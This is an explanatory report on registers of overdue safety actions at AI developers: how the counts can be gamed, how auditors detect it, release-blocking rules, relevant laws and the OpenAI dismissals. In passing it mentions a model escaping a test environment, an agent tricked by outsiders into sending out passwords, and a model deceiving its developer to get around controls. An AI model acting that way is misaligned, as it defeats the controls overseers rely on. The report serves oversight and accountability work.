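Of the 240 releases with an alarm, 60 lead to an incident, so an alarm raises the estimated chance of an incident from 10 to 25 percent. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Three in four alarms are false, and four in ten incidents come without warning. The indicator can't reliably predict incidents, but it could still be well worth having.

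Whether the indicator is useful depends on how the developer responds to an alarm and how much delay that response causes. Suppose 240 of 1,000 releases trigger an alarm, and each alarm delays the release by a week. The total delay is 240 weeks. If the extra week prevents half of the 60 incidents that had a warning, that is eight weeks of delay for each of the 30 incidents prevented. Eight weeks is a small delay for preventing a break-in at another company, but a large one for preventing an embarrassing but harmless answer.

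The alarm is much less informative about rarer events. If serious incidents followed only 1 percent of releases, the chance of one after the same alarm would be only 3 percent, with 33 false alarms for each correct one. An indicator that helps predict ordinary incidents may therefore be of little use for predicting a catastrophe, even if it is just as accurate. If the alarm sounded equally often before good and bad releases, the chance of an incident would be the same with or without an alarm.

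Estimating the three numbers from experience would take years. A developer with 20 releases a year and a 10 percent incident rate would need a decade to collect 20 incidents. If the alarm had sounded before 12 of them, the Wilson interval for the 60 percent figure would still run from 39 to 78 percent, and the models would have changed greatly by then. The Norwegian data on oil and gas backlogs can't substitute for the developer's own data.

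Slow learning also makes it harder to interpret an alarm that isn't followed by a serious incident. HSE suggests that if leading indicators are poor but the matching lagging indicator is satisfactory, the leading indicators are probably too far removed from the control that matters. If the leading indicators are on target but harm continues, it suggests the control itself is probably ineffective. This advice is good when harm is frequent enough to measure. With the invented numbers, five alarms in a row would pass without a serious incident about 24 percent of the time, so a manager who dropped the alarm after five such releases could easily be dropping one that works.

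## How the counts can be manipulated and how to detect it

Someone could clear all four overdue critical actions from the invented developer's June figures in an afternoon without repairing anything or making the model less dangerous. They could mark the password defect as fixed, give the biology classifier a later due date, rate one late monitoring test "serious" instead of "critical", and sign a risk acceptance for the other.

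### Changes to existing entries

When staff mark an action as finished without doing the work, the finding tends to be reopened later. A high share of reopened findings is therefore one sign of false closures, and a burst of closures just before the reporting date is another. To check, a reviewer from outside the team can repeat the final test on a random sample of closed actions. The invented developer closed 20 actions in the second quarter. If five of those closures were false, a random sample of six would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only two were false, the chance would be 52 percent. Because a sample can miss a small number of false closures, the reviewer should check every critical closure and sample only the rest.

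Counting overdue actions by their original due dates exposes extensions, as it did for Anthropic's isolated-network study, unless somebody overwrites those dates. The register's software should therefore record every change in a log that the team can't edit. A cheaper precaution is to have an outsider save a copy of the register each quarter and compare it with the next one.

The same copies expose narrowing, in which staff shrink a task until the work already done is enough to finish it. The reviewer should judge the closure against the original wording. If staff retire an action altogether, it drops off the list, but simple arithmetic can reveal that it has gone:

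Expected open actions = open at the start + newly opened − closed

For the second quarter, this gives 40 + 60 − 20 = 80, which matches the register. If the register had listed only 74, someone would have to account for the other six. Some might be duplicates or risk acceptances, but each should have a recorded reason.

Lowering the severity of a critical finding removes it from the count of critical actions, the count managers should read most closely. A downgrade is suspicious if it comes shortly before a due date or a release and nobody has learned anything new about the defect. To check a downgrade, a second person can rate the finding from its technical description, without seeing the earlier ratings or the due date. The findings they rate should include some that nobody has downgraded, so that they can't guess the expected answer.

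Risk acceptances are harder to judge because accepting a risk can be a sound decision. The warning signs are a cluster of acceptances before a release, acceptances with no expiry date, and a safety argument that still relies on the unfixed safeguard. A reviewer can ask the executive who signed to explain what an attacker could do and why that is tolerable. An executive who can't answer probably signed without understanding the risk. Reports should show new acceptances next to the overdue count, so that reclassifying an overdue action as an accepted risk doesn't hide it.

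### Misleading counts from accurate entries

A team can keep its overdue count low by setting distant due dates. A reviewer can detect this by comparing the team's deadlines with those set by other teams and in earlier quarters for defects of the same severity. Exposure time is a useful second check because it keeps increasing regardless of the deadline.

Even a conscientious team has a reason to ask for more time than it needs, because if it finishes a repair in ten days, its manager may allow only ten days for the next one. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, describes the same problem in Soviet factories. Planners based each year's target on the last year's output, so a wise director beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25.

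A team can keep its number of closures high by finishing easy items first while difficult work waits. This isn't always deceptive, since the team may be clearing small repairs while it waits for equipment. When this happens, the number of old open actions grows while closures stay steady, as in the invented register. Breaking down closures by severity and age shows which work the team is leaving undone.

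Manipulation is hardest to detect when a team doesn't record findings or doesn't look for them, because new entries would also become rarer if the model had become safer. A reviewer needs information that the team doesn't control, and staff interviews are a good source. The reviewer can ask ten engineers separately to name the worst unfixed weaknesses they know of, then look for each one in the register. If the engineers name 15 weaknesses and only 12 of them are in the register, it is missing a fifth. The reviewer can also check the register against bug-bounty submissions and customer complaints.

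Interviews can't reveal a weakness that nobody has looked for, so the reviewer also has to check how many attempts the red team made and how many hours it spent. The IChemE Safety Centre advises companies to look especially hard at leading measures when all of them are very good, because people are tempted to make them look better. It also wants companies to welcome bad results, because these give them a chance to act before an accident.

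### Waiting lists at US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to military veterans. In 2011 senior officials set a 14-day target for waiting times and based bonuses on meeting it, Medical Xpress (2014) reported. After complaints about the VA's Phoenix hospital system, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) compared the reported and actual waits for a random sample of 226 new patients' first primary-care appointments.

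| | Reported | Found by investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

Most of the difference arose because staff created the appointment long after the patient had asked for it, so the clock started late. An AI developer would get the same effect by entering red-team findings weeks after receiving them. (At least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some other care from the hospital system, such as emergency treatment, so the longer figure doesn't always mean 115 days without a doctor.)

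The official list held about 1,400 patients. The investigators found another 1,700 who were missing from it by checking enrolment requests, helpline printouts and referrals from other clinics. Of 1,138 newly enrolled veterans who were waiting for an appointment, only 53 were on the list. A reviewer could compare an AI developer's incoming bug reports with its register in the same way.

For returning patients, schedulers looked up the next free appointment and entered its date as the one the patient wanted, so the recorded wait was zero. Phoenix recorded no wait for 66 percent of returning patients' primary-care appointments. At other sites, supervisors told schedulers to "fix" waits of more than 14 days. Some schedulers overwrote the old appointment with a new one, which replaced the earlier dates. Investigators had trouble determining whether anyone at Phoenix had maliciously tampered with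 the data, because the VA had not turned on some of the scheduling system's audit controls.

Some staff entered false data because they were confused, and others because they were told to. In an audit by the Department of Veterans Affairs, 13 percent of scheduling staff said that supervisors or others had told them to enter a different date than the veteran had requested. The department concluded that the 14-day target was unattainable and blamed leaders for imposing it before they knew what resources it would take.

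The VA had known about such methods for years. In April 2010 a senior official sent its regional directors a list of "gaming strategies" and ways to detect them. One way was to look for clinics that met a 30-day standard even though their calendars were full for more than 30 days. According to the memo, this could have an innocent explanation, such as extra opening hours, but it was a reason to investigate. A reviewer at an AI developer could similarly question a team that promises every repair within a month when its engineers' work plan is already full for several months.

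The inspector general had also issued 18 reports on scheduling problems and delays since 2005. In 2007 it found that more than 180 of 300 referred patients should have been on a waiting list but were not. The VA disputed that audit and kept reporting high performance.

### English hospital targets and Goodhart's law

From 2001 the British government gave public health-care organisations in England annual star ratings, based on about 50 kinds of target. Organisations with poor results could be publicly shamed, and their managers could lose their jobs. One target required ambulance services to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some services managed only 40 percent. By the end of the target's first year in the ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

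Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In an accurate record, the number of responses declines unevenly from minute to minute, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes. An AI developer could look for the same pattern in its responses to severe alerts. If staff have 30 minutes to act, as at OpenAI, a cluster of responses at 29 minutes would be suspicious.

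Ambulance services also rated severity very differently. Some classed fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls as life-threatening, and others more than 50 percent.

Bevan and Hood link such behaviour to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. According to the law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people, because they change their behaviour when they know how the data will be used. In a safety register, closures may track real repairs quite well until managers start to reward closures.

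Hospital waiting lists had similar problems. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, had inappropriately adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Four trusts discovered the problem themselves, and the other five cases came to light only after outside pressure. Some junior staff had followed an incorrect procedure, while other changes looked deliberate.

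In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three, so an auditor who finds a wrong entry shouldn't assume that someone lied. Serious harm could also occur without any false record. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

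Under a newer English scheme, hospitals could earn £33 in 2025–26 for each case they closed above a baseline while checking their waiting lists for people who no longer needed treatment. The figures come from *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a critical list of MPs' questions and ministers' answers on the Office for Statistics Regulation's website. Spending on the checks came to £32.5 million. If all of that was paid at £33 a case, it covered about 986,000 closures, but the health department says it does not centrally hold the number of cases removed this way.

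*Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025) compares the expected and reported sizes of the English list, using the same arithmetic as the register check above. Over two years, an average of 244,578 cases a month, about 3 percent of the list, left it without being reported as completed.

NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) gives legitimate reasons for this gap, including duplicate entries and transfers between hospitals, so the gap does not prove that hospitals gamed the list. According to Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour down to non-clinical activity*, NHS England's head of statistics said that unreported removals had made up about 15 percent of departures for decades and were now below their pre-pandemic level. But HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* reported that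 experts attributed most of the improvement in March 2026, when the health service hit its annual target, to a record spike in these removals.

The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that the waiting-list statistics still met its code of practice but should be more transparent about these removals. An AI developer can avoid this dispute by recording why each action leaves its register, which is easy with 80 entries.

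### What the bonus bought at Texas City

At BP's Texas City refinery, the closure rate for safety actions fell from 95 to 79 percent after BP removed it from the bonus formula. Perhaps the bonus had motivated staff to complete the actions, and work slowed when it ended. It may instead have led them to mark unfinished actions as closed, in which case the lower rate was more accurate. The bonus may also have mattered little, since a 2003 maintenance assessment found that budget constraints had left most action items undone.

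Checking old closures could have distinguished between these explanations. Suppose 100 actions fell due in each year, so staff reported 95 closures in 2002 and 79 in 2004. An inspector could have checked 30 closures from each year against the equipment. If the bonus had paid for real work, nearly all the closures in both samples would have been genuine. If staff had reported the extra 16 closures in 2002 without doing the work, about five of the 30 closures from 2002 would have been false, and hardly any of those from 2004.

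Where later repairs had covered the evidence, records of hours worked and parts bought would have helped show whether the earlier work was done. A rush of closures at the end of the bonus year would have been another sign that repairs were being closed only on paper. If tight budgets were the cause, closures should have fallen most for expensive repairs, and they should also have fallen at refineries that had similar budget cuts but no change in bonuses.

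The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's evidence makes it plausible that staff closed actions on paper without doing the work, but it does not show how often this happened. The refinery's software let staff close jobs they had not done. After the furnace fire of March 2004, BP's own investigators wrote that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes". According to the site's 2005 safety plan, staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences, and the quality of process-safety actions was inconsistent.

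Rewards for safety results continued after the closure rate was removed. Shortly before the explosion, the head of the refinery praised supervisors for safety efforts that had led a senior executive to raise the site's bonus scores.

The IChemE Safety Centre urges caution about tying bonuses to process-safety measures. CCPS says that a good indicator should lead to correct conclusions even when people are under pressure to reach a particular result. Few measures tied to pay are likely to meet that standard, so an AI developer would do best to keep overdue counts out of pay. If it insists on rewarding closures, it should reward only those that pass a second test several months later, and it should never reward a team for having few findings.

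### Whether manipulation makes the counts worthless

Sceptics argue that any count tied to reward or publicity becomes worthless and penalises those who search hardest for problems. For example, the invented developer's large red-team exercise in June made it look worse than a competitor that ran none. Bevan and Hood mention similar anecdotal evidence from surgery, where publishing death rates made some surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who had the most to gain. Death rates were only about 2 percent, so one extra death could greatly change a surgeon's figure for the year.

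Defenders of the counts reply that publishing checked counts is still better than publishing none. Someone who falsifies a closure or a date has to change a specific entry, and an auditor can find that change. At Phoenix, investigators discredited the official average with a sample of 226 appointments, which they could not have done without a reported figure to compare with the records.

The English results support the defenders more than Goodhart's law might suggest. In March 2003 almost no patients in England had officially waited more than 12 months for hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had no doubt that the English system had worked. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, saying nobody knows how much of the reported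 improvement was genuine.

Patient surveys are better evidence than the hospitals' reported figures because hospitals did not supply the answers. In 2002–03, 69 percent of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department. Two years later, 77 percent said this, but the official figure was 96 percent. Emergency care had probably improved, but by less than the hospitals reported.

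Audits can expose a false count, but they protect nobody until someone with authority acts on them. In the Phoenix case, auditors had found false waiting times for years, but the practice continued. A reported average wait of 24 days may have been worse than no figure because it was reassuring. The acting inspector general told Congress that the gaming would end once someone lost a job or faced criminal charges for it, the Durango Herald reported. The Department of Veterans Affairs says that after the scandal it contacted more than 266,000 veterans to get them off waiting lists and into clinics.

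The defenders' argument works for false closures, altered dates and deleted entries, but not for distant deadlines or half-hearted searches. The last two require no falsification, so an auditor may find every entry correct. In those cases, the sceptics are right that rewards and publicity do damage.

Unpredictable checks make the other methods of manipulation riskier. Bevan and Hood recommend that people know the rules of an audit but not exactly when or what the auditors will check. Some English hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. An AI developer could prevent a similar rush by choosing the counting date at random after the quarter ends and using the copy of the register saved that day. Reviewers should also visit in person. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the US and Australia, where inspectors nearly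 always got a useful tip-off from a staff member during a visit.

### The measures that are hardest to fake

A team can easily fake an AI measure if it can improve the figure it is judged on through its own decisions. Keeping part of the evidence outside the developer's control makes the measure hard to fake.

| Measure | How someone could improve it without doing the work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
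| Success rate of outsiders' new attacks on the live system | Choose weak testers, or give their accounts stricter safeguards | Hard |
| Days from first outside access to system card | Conceal early access, or publish a card with little in it | Hard after a public launch |
| Exposure time, starting from an outside tester's report | Dispute the severity, or claim a repair that nobody has retested | Hard if the tester keeps a dated copy and does the retest |
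| Actions overdue by original due date | Set distant dates, or overwrite the originals | Moderate if an outsider keeps copies of the register |
| Share of required evaluations finished | Shorten the list, or count a partial test as finished | Moderate if the list is fixed in advance |
| Actions overdue by current due date | Approve extensions | Easy |
| Number of open findings | Search less | Very easy |

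The attack test is the strongest of these because its result depends on whether the model resists the attacks, whatever the register contains. Testers should use ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't recognise, and should choose their own methods. But each test covers only the safeguards the testers attack, and it can't show whether a postponed security project is late. For that, a developer still needs the count by original due date and a copy of the register that its own staff can't change.

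## Who should see the figures and what they should trigger

Counting overdue actions doesn't make anyone safer if the people who see the count can carry on as before. At Texas City, managers reported the falling closure rate for safety actions as high as a group executive, and the site responded by adding closing them to its goals.

A developer should decide how it will respond to the figures before it has them. When a release is a week away, everyone working on it has a reason to think that a missing test doesn't matter much, and they can usually find an argument for that. If a rule already exists, they have to argue for changing it, in writing and under their own names.

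### A ladder of responses

The thresholds in this table are illustrative. Nobody has tested which numbers work best at an AI developer.

| Illustrative trigger | Who must act | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Any action passes its current due date | The owner | Explain within two working days why the work is late and why nobody deferred it in time |
| An action needs a second deferral, or a critical action is 7 days past its current due date | A senior executive | Approve or refuse the deferral. If a critical action is already late, add staff, restrict the model or accept the risk by name |
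| Two critical actions are overdue at once, or one is 30 days past its original due date | The board | Read the entries within three days and record a decision |
| An action on the blocking list is unfinished | Whoever approves releases | The release waits |

An ordinary first deferral stays with the independent approver in the procedure proposed earlier.

The repair to the invented biology classifier was originally due on 1 June and was deferred once, to 22 June. The owner would have had to explain the delay by 24 June, and an executive would have had to act on 29 June. The 30-day rule, which counts from the original due date, would have brought the repair to the board on 1 July. Counting from the current due date would have delayed that until 22 July. The board would have known before either date, because four critical actions were overdue by 30 June.

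A count of overdue actions should prompt people to look at the register, but only particular unfinished actions should block a release. With the invented accuracy figures used earlier, three in four alarms triggered by two overdue critical actions would be false. That is acceptable when the directors only have to spend an hour reading after each alarm. It is much harder to justify when every alarm stops a release, and a team could avoid the stop by downgrading one entry.

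### What should block a release

A release should wait if any of these is true:

- A required evaluation of dangerous capabilities is unfinished on the version about to go out, and nobody has approved the reuse of an earlier result.
- The safety argument relies on a safeguard that has a critical finding marked "open" or "fixed, not verified".
- A safeguard in that argument does not yet run everywhere people will use the model.
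- The model will act as an agent, and nobody has tested its monitoring from the bad act to the human response.
- A model has escaped from a test environment, and staff have not verified the repair. This should also block the next test of the same kind, which would have stopped OpenAI from resuming its hacking tests on 7 July.

First internal use and first access for outside partners also count as releases. Late research projects, policy proposals and minor findings should not block a release, because staff would soon treat the whole list as a formality if they did.

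Blocking a release is sometimes more dangerous than approving it. Suppose a new version has one critical finding open, while the version in use has that finding and two others. Blocking the release would keep the worse model in service. The approver should be able to approve the replacement, provided that the new version has no new abilities and the remaining finding keeps its original due date.

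Blocking a release also does nothing about a weakness in a model that people already use. The equivalent response in that case is to switch off whatever the weakness affects. For the hypothetical agent that outsiders could trick into sending out passwords, the developer could remove its access to passwords until the fix passes a retest.

Strict rules can also discourage people from admitting that a rule applies. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that its old commitment to pause gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold. The same could happen with a blocking list, because the easiest way to unblock a release is to downgrade a critical finding to "serious".

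Overriding a blocking action openly is better than quietly downgrading it. The board could be allowed to release a model despite a blocking action if it records its reasons beforehand and every later report includes the override. Several overrides a year would mean that either the list of blocking actions is too strict or the board grants overrides too readily.

Anthropic's board already has a narrower role of this kind. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors, must both approve a Risk Report when the decision to proceed rests partly on the model adding little to existing risk. GovAI suggested going further by requiring the board's approval before the company deploys any model above a set level of capability. It thought this would increase accountability with little effort. That seems right, though the directors' judgment would depend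 on the information they receive.

### What each audience needs

| Audience | Detail it needs | What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Every entry, with its owner and both due dates | Someone leaks a working attack | Keep attack instructions in a separate file for the people doing the repair |
| Board | Overdue critical actions by name, exposure time and overrides | Managers soften the news | Have someone outside the product team present the figures |
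| Regulator | Counts by severity and by both due dates, with a note on search effort | An honest entry becomes evidence for a fine | Treat a deferral approved on time more leniently than an unrecorded delay |
| Public | Totals at each release, and details of findings after verified closure | Attackers go looking for the weakness, or critics punish the developer that publishes | Combine all safeguards in the totals, and use one form for all developers |

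Staff should see the most because they are most likely to notice when a repair marked as finished is incomplete. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It removes some material from the public version to protect intellectual property and avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. But a roadmap of goals is less sensitive than a list of working attacks, so a developer that copied this arrangement for its register would still need the separate file for those attacks.

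A board needs far less detail, but it needs it in time to act. Waiting for a quarterly meeting is too slow when a critical defect is in a model that the developer may replace after two months.

Attackers gain little from learning that a developer has four overdue critical actions, but from "one critical finding open, biology classifier" they learn where to search and that there is a critical flaw to find. Public totals should therefore combine all safeguards until the repairs have passed their retests. Combined totals are less useful to outside researchers, which is a reason to give the regulator the breakdown.

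Legal exposure is harder to manage, because an overdue entry is a dated record that the developer knew about a problem and had not fixed it. A cautious lawyer might advise engineers to describe problems vaguely, set no deadlines or discuss the worst findings by telephone. Each of these would make the figures look better and the register less useful. A regulator can reduce the temptation by promising leniency for problems that a developer records and reports promptly. The promise should not cover a developer that records the same overdue fix every quarter and does nothing.

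Anthropic publishes more about its missed and altered goals than its competitors do, and this candour already exposes it to more criticism. Plants avoid this problem by keeping overdue counts internal, since API considers Tier 4 figures too site-specific to publish, and AI developers' registers are no easier to compare. But the public can't inspect a model the way a local authority can inspect a refinery, so if developers published nothing, people would have only their assurances. If every large developer had to publish the same few totals, a company with a high figure would at least not be singled out because it was the only one to publish.

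### What the law requires

No law in force in December 2026 requires an AI developer to count its overdue safety actions, but being late can already be an offence under California and European Union law. New York's comparable law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) place most of their duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

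| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, but signing the Code is voluntary |
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Developers that sign the Code commit to it |
| Report on a new model | No later than deployment | No later than deployment | To the EU's AI Office by market launch, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
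| Report of a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Count of overdue actions? | No | No | No |

Both state laws shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. In California a developer may choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

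For overdue work, the law's most important requirement is that developers follow their own frameworks. If a framework promises to repair critical weaknesses within 30 days and a repair takes 45, California's attorney general can sue. If the framework only promises to repair them "promptly", a violation is much harder to prove, so the law gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

Whether a missed date is a violation also depends on which document counts as the framework. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, so missing a date in the company's roadmap is not automatically a violation. Even a proven violation would cost a developer little. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which these duties begin, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. An EU fine could cost more, since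 3 percent of a €10 billion turnover is €300 million. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had been able to impose such fines since 2 August.

The incident-reporting deadlines do little to expose a backlog, because most of them concern harm that has already happened. In both state laws, for example, stolen model weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft causes death or injury. The category that comes closer to a warning covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

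New York has a better rule for when the time limit starts. Its 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't gain time by putting off its determination.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a record of late work. It details how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to check at least once a year whether it has followed its own framework. It must record each failure and the reasons for it, and plan a remedy if it might fail again. That record would include a missed test if the framework had set a deadline for it. But the checks can be a year apart, and a developer could release and withdraw a model between them.

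*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the state's act on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to explain each deviation from the act and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also barred developers from making the auditor's pay depend on the results. The auditor's recommendations would fit naturally in an action register, with the next audit as the deadline. The published summary of the act includes no requirement for the auditor to count overdue recommendations.

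New York could get a count of overdue critical actions without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The simplest would be to add to the quarterly summary of internal risks the number of critical actions past their original due date and the number past their current one. That summary is confidential, so the addition would not help attackers.

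Congress could still override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would do so, while also imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. The government would need evidence to decide which models to block, and a list of overdue critical actions would be an obvious thing to request.

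### Evaluators inside the company

A regulator that receives four numbers every quarter can't tell whether they are true, but an evaluator who works inside the company could check them against the register and the repairs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included such evaluators in the legislation he outlined in November 2026. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The end of that wait would be a natural deadline for clearing the blocking list.

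As of 5 December, Anthropic had not yet published its proposal on embedded evaluators, due on 15 December. Three details of such a proposal would matter most for overdue work. Evaluators should be able to read the whole register without asking for each entry. They should be able to tell the board and the regulator about an overdue critical action without the company's permission. And the company should not be able to end their access for doing so.

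Without the last two, an embedded evaluator could know about every late repair and be unable to mention any of them. METR published its October review of Anthropic's risk report intact, but only because the company chose not to use its veto. Evaluators should also rotate, because people who share an office with the safety team for a year may start to find its excuses reasonable. Rotation will be difficult while few organisations can do the work.

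Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and events at OpenAI have made that less certain.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

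The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

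The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. OpenAI may be unable to say more without exposing the information it wants to protect, but its silence leaves other employees unsure what is allowed.

That uncertainty damages a register no matter who is right. An engineer who isn't sure whether a finding may be shared with an outside evaluator has a good reason not to write it down. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are correct, OpenAI could see fewer new findings recorded over the following months and mistake the drop for an improvement. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026)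 reports that twenty House Democrats later asked the company to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight exists.

California's SB 53 may not protect an engineer who tells an outside evaluator such as METR about an overdue repair. The act bars retaliation against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Other whistleblower laws might still apply to a report to METR.

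SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The person who made the report must get a monthly update, and the directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except those that accuse them. A developer could easily connect this channel to its register, so that a report about an unfixed weakness becomes an entry with an owner and a due date but not the name of the person who raised it.

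Developers should also decide in advance what staff may show an outside evaluator. A workable rule would let staff show the evaluator everything in the register except a few listed items, such as customers' data and the text of the most dangerous attacks. The company could not dismiss an employee who followed this rule for how they shared an entry, and if it dismissed someone for breaking the rule, it could cite the exception they broke.
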